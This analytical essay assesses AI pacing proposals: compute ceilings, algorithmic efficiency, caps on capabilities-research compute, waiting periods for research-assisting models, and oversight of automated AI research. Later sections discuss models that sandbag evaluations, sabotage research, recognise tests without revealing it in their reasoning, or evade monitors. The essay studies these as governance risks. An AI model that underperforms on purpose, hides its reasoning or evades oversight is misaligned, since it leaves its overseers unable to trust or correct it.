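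The draft treaty restricts research because of this remaining growth. Scher and colleagues argue that if efficiency triples each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch becomes three times smaller each year, until ordinary consumer computers become dangerous. They doubt that any tolerable inspection system could keep working for more than a few years at that rate. Progress can also come in jumps with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which is about two years of ordinary progress. Someone might also find a way to build AI with far less compute than current methods need.

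The restrictions would cover methods that make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training across scattered clusters, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and the design of better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. These restrictions go far beyond a compute checkpoint and would limit what scientists may study and publish. If Scher and colleagues are right that a ceiling cannot last without them, a developer or government that adopts only the ceiling should treat it as a temporary measure, good for a few years.

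### How fast efficiency improves

The number of years depends on how quickly efficiency improves, which nobody knows well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of two to six times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three similar figures. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed at a fourfold gain each year, and a study of open-model prices found a gain of about threefold. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure is only a guess and the other two measure different things. Epoch AI measured training compute and the price study measured the price of running a model, and these could easily have improved at different rates.

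*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects four estimates with their margins of error. Karthik Tadepalli works at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. The table shows his figures converted to yearly gains, along with a much higher estimate from MIRI.

| What becomes cheaper | Gain per year | Margin of error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training language models to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 | Tadepalli |
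| Running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 | Tadepalli |
| Training image classifiers to a fixed performance | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 | Tadepalli |
| Training language models, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1 times | – | Tadepalli |
| Training a model that catches up with an earlier one | about 60 times | – | MIRI |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level on an index of test scores falls by a factor of 60 each year, halving about every two months. For each level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The 60× figure is an average of the rates from these lines, weighted by the author's judgement.

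Some of this gain may have little to do with better algorithms. Developers may have trained small recent models on the outputs of larger ones, whose training compute the estimate would not include, or tuned the small models to the tests. But if someone has already trained a dangerous model, a ceiling has to prevent others from catching up, and a small developer can train on that model's outputs without exceeding the permitted compute. If every developer stopped before training such a model, there would be no outputs to copy, and the lower estimates would be a better guide.

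Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and found that efficiency gains were much larger at large scale. For models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might amount to a 20-fold gain, which is less than the 32-fold gain from better chips. An earlier estimate for models at the frontier was 22,000-fold. By their measure, 72% of the gain at 2023 levels of compute came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

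A compute ceiling may be somewhat more effective than past estimates of efficiency gains suggest. Those estimates come from a period when models kept growing, and they partly reflect the benefit of using the same ideas at larger scale. A ceiling would remove that benefit. Nobody has measured how large the remaining gains would be for models that stay at 10²⁷ FLOP, a scale at which many scale-dependent ideas already help.

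The rate of efficiency gains is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but reports that other reasonable assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to estimate the rate directly from individual models. At a fixed amount of training compute, capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on their scale, with a median of about 0.4.

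Epoch AI also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better training data instead of new algorithms. If so, a ban on algorithm research alone would miss the main source of progress. The draft treaty addresses this for medium-sized runs, because its list of approved methods covers how developers select and generate data.

In Tadepalli's own model, whether progress accelerates depends heavily on the rate of efficiency gains. He models AI research as a set of tasks and asks whether the software feedback loop could sustain itself without more human researchers. For that to happen, AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and the compute needed to run it must also fall quickly enough. He combined the four estimates into a central rate of about 2.5 times a year and ran 200,000 simulations, varying each uncertain input. Progress accelerated in 49% of them, though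 he does not treat that share as a probability. It accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Tadepalli concludes that a government that wants to slow AI should target efficiency gains. At his central estimate, each doubling of research effort yields 1.07 doublings of efficiency, and cutting that yield by about 6% would prevent a self-sustaining acceleration in the model. At the top of his range, 2.52, the cut would have to be about 60%. A ceiling on training runs does not limit efficiency directly, but it could do so indirectly by depriving researchers of the compute they need for experiments. Tadepalli's model leaves those experiments out.

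### The compute behind past innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute researchers needed to find better algorithms. Peter Barnett, who also works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All of them concern pre-training, the initial run that gives a language model its general abilities. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations behind all the models in its experiments. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the chips.

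Some of the totals are very small. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, and a single run at the draft treaty's ceiling uses 25,000 times as much. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, often because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers can check without training a whole model. An innovation that takes few operations may still need many chips. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across a large cluster, needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s, so a cap on cluster size could have stopped it even though a cap on total operations would not have.

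Barnett then checked which innovations would have fitted under various caps:

- A cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2 would have blocked about half.
- A cap on hardware at the speed of eight H100s would also have blocked about half.

He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight. The draft treaty leaves clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored, which helps explain why Scher and colleagues want to restrict the research itself.

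Excluding innovations that used almost no operations, Barnett found that the compute required for a new innovation had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Hardware speed had grown by a factor of 2.1 a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys had grown by a factor of only about 1.3. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need 10²⁴ FLOP and around 1,000 H100s, and caps at that level might slow progress. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would still not affect most such work in 2028.

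Barnett's study counted only published experiments, so it omits failed attempts, innovations that companies keep secret, and many later tests at larger scale. The true amount of compute was therefore higher. But researchers under a cap would have run smaller experiments and dropped weak ideas sooner, so a cap might have blocked fewer innovations than his count suggests. He also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, and other kinds of post-training. Experiments there may need less compute, but he warns that this could change as developers spend more on it.

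A larger problem is that the count gives every innovation equal weight. If most of the progress came from a few changes, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the effect of a cap depends on which half of the innovations it would have blocked. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, reports that the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply find them in small models and scale them up.

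This finding is compatible with Barnett's figure for the transformer, though the two seem to conflict. The transformer's inventors used little compute, but its advantage over older networks was small in small models and became very large later. Researchers under a tight cap could have invented it without learning how valuable it was. Very tight caps might therefore slow the most important advances more than Barnett's count implies, while a ceiling on individual runs set near today's frontier would hardly affect those advances.

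### What a limit on training runs leaves out

A ceiling on single training runs also does not cover most of automated research, including experiments. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024 would have bought about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, most of it for work other than final training runs. A company can run a thousand experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP each, which together use as much compute as Aguirre's limit allows for one model, while each run uses only a thousandth of that limit.

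Reinforcement learning is hard to count toward a compute limit because a developer can divide it into many stages after the initial run. The draft treaty sets a lower limit for post-training than for initial training, but as worded, that limit applies to each run. Aguirre would instead add the compute used to fine-tune a model, and to prepare the fine-tuning data, to the compute used in its original training. This would prevent a developer from staying under the ceiling by splitting one long run into several short ones.

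Aguirre treats distillation the same way. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model acquires abilities that would have taken much more compute to develop from scratch. He adds the larger model's training compute to the total. A small model distilled from one that had used 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore break the limit, however little compute its own training took. To enforce this, an inspector would have to know where the training data came from.

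Aguirre's general rule is to count every computation that could have affected the finished model, back to the last significant change made by a person. Trials that people discard on their own judgement do not count. If AI agents design the experiments, choose among the results and write the training code, there may be no human change at which to stop counting, and all of the agents' computing would seem to belong to the next model's total. The rule would close most of the gaps in principle, but a developer would have to trace how thousands of agents had influenced one another's work, and small disagreements about what counts as a significant human change could greatly alter the total.

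Running finished models is the most serious omission, because it supplies the labour in automated research. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run a copy. He warns that models able to automate AI research could improve algorithms very quickly without any large training run. Efficiency gains make this omission more serious. Tadepalli uses "effective compute" to mean the research labour that a fixed stock of chips supplies by running AI models, and at his central rate it multiplies by about 2.5 every year.

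Scher and colleagues would let existing models keep running, partly because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI research much by themselves. They said that monitoring would become harder if capable models arrived before a treaty. METR found that Anthropic's use of AI caused most of the recent acceleration in the company's research, which suggests that such models are already arriving, although people at Anthropic still direct the work.

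The philosopher Toby Ord made a broader objection in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A limit on training compute is a good proxy for danger only if a model's ability is mostly fixed once training ends. But inference, the running of a trained model, also matters, because reasoning models do better when they compute for longer before answering. Someone with enough chips can therefore increase a model's ability after training, and a model below the limit may perform like one above it. Ord also considered that a company could use the extra computing internally to train its next model to immediately give the answers that its current model reaches only after long computation, and then repeat the process with the new model.

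Barnett points out that if a model becomes dangerous only with a great deal of inference, perhaps only large clusters can supply it, and inspectors may already be monitoring those. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on running models is also meant to address the problem. But he defines the rate by the time and compute between one output and the next in a series, so a company could perhaps run many separate series and keep each one below the limit. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of its chips, Google DeepMind could have run about 16 clusters of that speed at the end of 2025. Automated research is well suited to separate series because many agents can work on different experiments at the same time.

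### Lower ceilings and limits on total compute

Supporters of ceilings can reply that governments can adjust them. Aguirre would let the international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers could prove that larger models were safe. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately when delay would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the US and China both accepted it.

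If efficiency triples every year, an agency would have to lower a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP to about 4 × 10²⁴ within five years to keep the same capability out of reach. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, the ceiling would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²³. The agency would have to set the ceiling without knowing the true rate. If it assumed a threefold gain and the true gain was sixfold, the effective compute of the largest legal run would still double every year. If it assumed a sixfold gain and the true gain was threefold, that effective compute would halve every year, and the agency would soon be banning models that had been legal and harmless.

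Limits on clusters would have to fall as well. If a threshold of 16 H100s were cut to a third each year, it would be below one chip after three years. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Lower limits would also give evaders more reason to spread a training run over several small clusters. Barnett discusses limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he accepts that a competent adversary might evade the providers.

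Lowering the ceiling also doesn't remove the models that developers trained under a higher one. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, there were already between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, many of which anyone could download. Barnett calls verified deletion of a model an unsolved problem. The files of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies behind. He also lists continued algorithmic progress among developments that are almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method. An agency that expects to lower its ceiling later therefore has a reason to start low, although society would have given up useful models unnecessarily if the danger turned out to be small.

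The other remedy is to limit a developer's total compute over a period. In his 2025 study, Barnett describes a budget that resets at regular intervals or after an audit. Cloud providers or counters built into the chips could enforce it. Failed experiments, reinforcement learning, distillation and research agents would all count toward the budget, and splitting a run into parts would not help a developer get around it. Like a ceiling on single runs, the budget would become less restrictive as efficiency improved, so someone would still have to keep lowering it.

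A total budget also has to be very small before it slows the search for better algorithms much. Barnett gives the example of 10²¹ FLOP a month, which is less than two H100s would perform at 25% utilisation. An AI company could not serve its customers or do much safety research with so little compute. To stay in business, it would need a separate allowance for the work that makes its models more capable, and somebody would have to decide which computations count towards that allowance.

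## Limits on the share of compute spent on capabilities research

Several proposals that followed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter let a developer own as many chips as it can buy but use only a set share of its compute to make its models more capable. Like a budget for total compute, this limit covers experiments and research agents as well as training runs. The developer can use the rest to serve customers, which pays for the business, or to do safety research.

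The AI Futures Project, which also produced AI 2027, published the most detailed set of options in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), soon after the letter. The group assumes that the US government would impose the limits, though it thinks state laws or agreements between companies might be enough for some of them. A government could begin with a complete halt, then replace it with either a required division of compute or a rule about which models may assist research. The group would eventually prefer a limit on the risk that each company creates, but thinks such a limit needs more preparation and gives officials more room for abuse. A rule about compute shares applies equally to every frontier company, so an official could not easily use it to punish one of them.

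### Sending all compute to customers

The simplest option would require companies to use 100% of their compute for external inference, leaving idle any chips that customers don't need. Companies could not run experiments, train models or use their own agents for research, so this amounts to a pause during which they could still serve customers. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order it with almost no preparation, and intends it as a stopgap until officials can enforce something less drastic.

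Some progress would continue during the pause. A company that expected the pause could generate and store large amounts of training data before it began. Its staff could also keep finding more efficient ways to run finished models. The AI Futures Project calls these the biggest pitfalls, but points out that companies still could not train a frontier model.

The pause would also stop safety research that needs compute. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt that research but expects it to be hard to distinguish from capabilities research. The pause could be expensive as well. Anthropic used no more than 27% of its compute to serve paying customers in the first half of 2026, so it would need almost four times as much customer use to keep all its chips busy, and would probably have to charge much lower prices to get it.

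### A floor for customers and a floor for safety research

A less drastic rule would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute for external inference and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities research, including training, experiments and research agents. Either minimum alone could slow progress if the government set it high enough. The AI Futures Project combines them so that companies keep most of their revenue while safety research gets far more compute.

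A company could get around the customer floor by selling access to a partner that uses the model to generate training data, or to run the practice tasks that reinforcement learning requires, and then buying back the best results. It could also train on records of its ordinary customers' conversations. In both cases, compute that officially serves customers would be improving the next model. To prevent this, the proposal would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data or anything else they keep from external inference. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check this, although the AI Futures Project thinks harsh penalties and protection for whistleblowers might be enough.

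The safety floor is harder to police because most research will probably serve both safety and capabilities. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant. Companies understand their own research much better than a regulator can, so they would usually win an argument about how to classify a project. The AI Futures Project would avoid most of these arguments by requiring companies to publish what they do with the safety allocation, an idea it credits to Evan Hubinger. A company that used the allocation for capabilities research would pay for all the compute but share the benefits with its competitors. Companies could also donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits.

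A company that has to publish its safety research may avoid using its best code and newest methods in that research, so the results might reveal little about the models that matter most. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and appeal to the auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the full records and ensure that the company published any progress on capabilities. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to be harmless even if companies misused all of it, and rise to 25% once the arrangement worked. The group also considers a version without publication competitive. In that version, auditors would estimate how much each company could gain from capabilities insights in its safety research, and the government would adjust the minimum accordingly.

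Publishing the findings of disguised capabilities research removes the company's private advantage, but it also lets every developer read them, which may speed up the whole field more than keeping them secret would. The AI Futures Project recognises part of this problem, since it is more willing to publish algorithmic secrets under an international agreement than under an American law that leaves Chinese developers free to use them.

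To project the effect of the two minimums, the group assumed that they would begin when AI could fully automate software engineering. It also assumed that the safety research would help capabilities as much as spending another 5% of the company's compute on capabilities research, making the effective capabilities share 10%. That is equivalent to counting a fifth of the safety allocation as capabilities research. If half of it counted, the effective share would be 17.5%.

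The government would need a way to notice such leaks. The AI Futures Project wants it to test companies' models, including unreleased ones, and to adjust the minimums if capabilities rise too fast. A company might train its models to do badly on these tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on research tasks, which should reveal any hidden ability, and by having AI systems review the company's research for signs that it trained models to underperform.

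### Allowing only older models to assist research

An alternative to dividing compute is to limit which models may do the research. The AI Futures Project suggests that, for AI research, companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could use as much compute as they liked, but the rule would slow the software feedback loop because they would have to wait nine months before using each new model to help build its successor.

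The age rule slows research more when models are improving quickly. Suppose AI's contribution to research doubles every 18 months. A nine-month-old model then contributes about 71% as much as a company's newest model. If the contribution doubles every three months, the older model contributes only an eighth as much. The AI Futures Project's projections follow the same pattern. Compared with the minimums for customers and safety, the age rule allows faster progress at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow research only slightly.

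The rule would also have applied to the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, where AI mainly assists human researchers. It would delay when a model could sabotage research or train the next model to share its goals. The public would probably get to use each new model before the company's researchers did, which would give society more time to respond.

Auditors would have to examine a model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do. The project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. One fallback is to require companies to do published safety research and ban them from using any other compute for safety research. Under the rule, a company could still run many more copies of its older models, which could make up for part of the delay.

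A milder version gained prominent support at the end of November 2026. Dario Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen, before a significantly more capable model could help to improve future models. He also committed Anthropic to a 14-day period as an experiment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave the AI Futures Project's projections for both periods:

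| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges. For the longer period, Lifland generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's proposed rule would cover only significantly more capable models, so companies could still use a series of smaller upgrades. Lifland welcomed the proposal but wanted a longer wait.

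### The 15% cap

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026), by two members of the AI Futures Project, turns the idea of compute shares into a more concrete plan. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and the companies would then shift compute away from capabilities research. The plan caps the share of compute for capabilities research and leaves companies more freedom over the rest than fixed minimums for customers and safety would.

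Larsen and Dean define capabilities research broadly, as any use of compute that makes models more capable, even if the same work also makes them safer. This includes experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering data, training, and using AI internally for any of these. They admit that there are many borderline cases, but think the exact definition matters little as long as companies cannot use their other internal compute in ways that greatly advance capabilities. Companies must also report customer use that feeds into training as a separate entry in the disclosure.

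In the plan's hypothetical example, a company shifts its compute so that the share used for capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, counting customer use that feeds into training.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
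| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI's own research. They describe the estimate as rough and the delay as "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI systems from taking control. They want governments to use the year to establish a more durable arrangement, such as MIRI's draft treaty or the AI Futures Project's own plan for a US-China deal.

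The estimate presumably comes from the AI Futures Model, a simulation the group uses for its other projections about pacing. In August the group ran the simulation with the median judgements of two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, about how AI progress would otherwise unfold. The results therefore depend on personal forecasts as well as data. The estimated delay could be quite different depending on whether the simulation has AI research accelerating sharply soon or only years later.

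Forecasters also disagree about when AI would fully automate AI research without the delay. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a response to newly shortened forecasts, thezvi puts the chance of this happening in 2027 somewhat below 50% and says the AI Futures Project puts it higher. If the group is right, a year's delay would probably push this to 2028.

### A worked example

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of what a 15% cap does. Take the example's figure of 64% for capabilities research itself, which is an illustration and not a measurement of any company. Cutting it to 15% divides the compute for capabilities research by

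64 ÷ 15 = 4.3

which is 2.1 halvings. If the company's total compute doubles every seven months, growth cancels the cut after

2.1 × 7 months = about 15 months

At that point, the company is using as much compute for capabilities research as it did on the day the cap began. Without the cap, it would be using 4.3 times as much. The cap leaves the company about 15 months behind where it would have been, and the gap does not grow however long the cap lasts.

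The next table repeats the calculation for the AI Futures Project's 5% share, with and without its assumed leak from safety research, and for slower growth in total compute.

| Share after the cut | Research compute divided by | Months to regain the old level if total compute doubles every 7 months | Months if it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.3 | 15 | 25 |
| 10% (5% plus the leak) | 6.4 | 19 | 32 |
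| 5% | 12.8 | 26 | 44 |

With compute doubling every seven months, cutting the share to a third adds only 11 months of delay. So the growth rate of total compute matters at least as much as the choice between these caps.

Progress depends on accumulated research as well as the current rate of research. Suppose the company's compute for capabilities research has always doubled every seven months. The following table shows how long the company needs, once the cap begins, to multiply all the research compute it has ever used by a given factor.

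| Accumulated research compute | Months without the cap | Months with a 15% cap | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 | 16.8 | 9.8 |
| 4 times | 14 | 26.5 | 12.5 |
| 8 times | 21 | 34.6 | 13.6 |
| 16 times | 28 | 42.2 | 14.2 |

The delay approaches 14.7 months but never exceeds it, and two-thirds of it comes before the first doubling. This is close to the one-year delay that Larsen and Dean estimate, but it only weakly supports their figure because the arithmetic omits most of what an AI simulation would include.

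The most important omission is AI's contribution to research. A company under a cap would develop weaker research agents, which would lengthen the delay further. Better algorithms would shorten it by letting the company do more with its remaining compute. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, effective compute for research would return to its old level in about eight months instead of 15. That estimate understates the delay, because less research would also slow efficiency gains.

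Research also may not slow in proportion to its compute. A company would cancel its least promising experiments first, and it would still have its human staff. If a tenfold cut in compute made research 2.5 times slower, a 4.3-fold cut would make it only about 1.8 times slower. But if research depends on frontier-sized experiments, as in the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, the 4.3-fold cut could slow it much more.

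The starting share may be lower than 64%. OpenAI used about half of its compute for R&D in 2025, and some of that was not capabilities research. A cut from 50% to 15% takes about 12 months to wear off.

The cap could change how fast total compute grows. For every extra chip-hour of capabilities research, a company would need 5.7 extra chip-hours of other uses, which gives it a reason to buy more chips and to serve customers at almost any price. It could also keep old chips running idle if the rules counted them in the total. But investors might pay for fewer chips if they expected slower progress.

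*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models a slowdown in the growth of compute. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete reliably. In the model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving one halves the other. A cap on the share of compute spent on capabilities research, by contrast, lowers research compute once and then lets it grow as fast as before. In a model of this kind, the cap would delay AI developers somewhat but leave the later pace of progress unchanged. The model assumes that AI does not set off a rapid acceleration through software alone, the case that supporters of a cap fear most.

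### When a constant share buys time

The AI Futures Project made a similar criticism of its own proposal in August. A company that must keep capabilities research to a constant share of its compute gains most of its extra time at relatively low levels of capability. The group would much rather have that time later, when mistakes would be more dangerous and more capable AI systems could help with safety research and governance. It criticized the rule that only older models may assist research for the same reason, although more of that rule's effect comes at higher levels of capability.

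A government could respond by lowering the cap as capabilities rise. It would have to halve the cap every seven months to keep research compute constant while total compute doubles every seven months. A 15% cap would fall to about 0.4% after three years. Companies would probably resist each reduction, and auditors would have to measure an ever smaller share accurately.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* avoids this problem by limiting the amount of R&D compute instead of its share. Companies would face a hard cap on total R&D compute, a progressive tax on what they used below the cap, and a separate limit on individual training runs. The caps could rise, but only if somebody decided to raise them, whereas the allowance under a constant share rises whenever a company buys more chips. The essay opposes simple pauses because a pause that comes too early may add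 no time in the period when society needs it most, which is much the same as the AI Futures Project's criticism of constant shares.

Extra time at a low level of capability still has some value, however. If a company cannot protect its models from theft, or stop rivals from training on their outputs, that time limits what those rivals can gain. The AI Futures Project also warns that a government that plans to wait may never act. It may change its mind, or it may recognise one milestone only after companies have passed a more dangerous one. Acting early gives up some of the US lead over China, though ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) concludes that limits on American companies' compute would probably not eliminate it.

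By December the AI Futures Project was defending caps on research compute more strongly. Lifland disagreed with Amodei, who preferred to block models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. The group's objection to a constant share still applies, but a cap that begins soon can give governments time to prepare something better.

A company under a cap keeps all its chips, so it could move them back into research if the cap ended suddenly. In the worked example, its compute for capabilities research would jump by a factor of 4.3. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes a similar objection to the AI Futures Project's international plan, which would let huge amounts of compute accumulate while software progress stopped. If the agreement broke down, that compute would make an intelligence explosion much faster. The AI Futures Project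 considers this less of a problem for domestic limits, which would probably last about a year and leave less time for unused research compute to build up.

### Moving resources only after a threshold

Under the Institute for Progress's plan, a developer would shift compute and talent away from automated research only after crossing a threshold for severe risk. It could use those resources to serve customers, do safety research, or build what the institute calls resilience, which is society's ability to withstand the effects of new AI capabilities, for example through stronger cybersecurity and protection against biological attacks.

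The institute does not argue that automated research already justifies such a shift. For now, it wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing AI, to write guidelines with companies and outside experts. The guidelines would set the thresholds, specify how much human oversight automated research needs, and explain how to move researchers and compute without making the companies commercially unviable. If a threshold were crossed, the government would consider a reallocation but would not automatically impose one. The institute says that nobody needs to follow the guidelines exactly, and that their main value is in making government and industry plan ahead.

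This version has very little downside if automated research turns out to be harmless. People who expect AI progress to continue at its present rate could agree to a threshold because they do not expect anyone to cross it, while people who expect an explosion would get a plan for one. Under a cap that starts on a fixed date, the sceptics would have to accept its drawbacks before the evidence has persuaded them. The institute also worries that a government without a plan might react to public alarm with something much cruder, such as a ban on data centres.

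The institute's plan depends on whether the government can distinguish risky research from harmless work. Fist, Khan and colleagues warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) that without better verification technology, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing". A conditional plan also has less time to work than a cap already in force. Officials would have to recognise that a developer had crossed the threshold, agree on a response and then get the developer to move its compute, perhaps while capabilities were rising faster than ever. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies start now by reserving 5–20% of their compute for published safety research. This would shorten the last step and let auditors practise before the stakes were high.

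The threshold could be hard to recognise even with a precise definition. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, if automation is a plausible cause. In the documents for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared this definition with METR's public report on the company and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

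## When to stop: signs that developers are losing oversight

Developers could lose oversight gradually. Engineers might stop reading some of the code, then rely on summaries of the experiments, and eventually ask one AI system whether another has done its work properly. A checkpoint has to stop research while people can still judge it. The third premise of the case for a checkpoint is that a developer can notice the loss of oversight early enough and act on it.

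### More work than people can read

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimated how much text automated researchers might produce. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lermen assumed 10,000 agents, each writing about 1,000 tokens a second:

10⁴ agents × 10³ tokens per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10¹² tokens a day

A thousand people who each read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would read about 100 million words a day on average. The agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much. If the number of agents grew as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, which has increased about 3.3-fold a year, after four years they would write about a million times as much as those people could read.

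The comparison overstates the problem somewhat, because nobody needs to read every line. The head of a human laboratory doesn't read all her researchers' notes, but she can question the researchers and has some idea of which notes matter.

Few suspicious cases reach a person at Anthropic, according to the company's figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system examined finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week went to people, or one for every 2,000 transcripts flagged. Staff also see the work of the agents they direct themselves, so these cases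 are only part of human oversight. Whether 50 is enough depends on how well the automated review ranks the flagged transcripts, which outsiders cannot check.

A developer that cannot read everything needs AI systems to summarize it. In Lermen's example, the summaries could keep only about a ten-thousandth of the original, and a few years later only a millionth. Readers must trust the system's choice of what to leave out. Lermen also expects people to check less carefully after the first few summaries turn out to be right, as researchers have observed with other kinds of automation.

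There is some evidence that people are already reviewing code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined code changes at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects, where review comments are public. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, a typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled, while human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes that showed signs of AI use and to 46% for other changes. The share of changes that received a formal review fell much less, and it stayed at about 80% for changes without signs of AI use.

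Reviewers may be commenting less because the code is better. Contributors may also have hidden their use of AI, and open-source projects differ from the leading developers in many ways. Still, some staff at those developers describe the same trend. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more and thinks researchers are losing the will to take ownership of model-driven work. They also cite randomised experiments in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at finding errors.

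### Less legible reasoning, and AI that checks AI

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use automated monitors to search this text for signs of deception or sabotage. This works only if the written reasoning includes what the monitor needs to find. Lermen reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview during tests and found signs in 29% of transcripts that the model had recognised it was being tested. The model's written reasoning mentioned this in only about 1% of transcripts. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a monitor should have this information.

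Future models may reveal less of their reasoning. Researchers are experimenting with models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, which could be more efficient. An automated researcher told to improve efficiency might adopt this method without anyone deciding that the loss of oversight was acceptable. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that more capable systems can become harder to monitor and that safety work may not keep pace.

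As people read less, developers use AI to check AI. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon, whom Bodkin and colleagues also quote, said that staff had little choice but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading model, read the output of another. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads each proposed change to the company's code. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. That would have been an improvement, since those bugs had reached users despite the checks in place at the time. But a reviewer that uses the same model as the code's author may miss the same mistakes.

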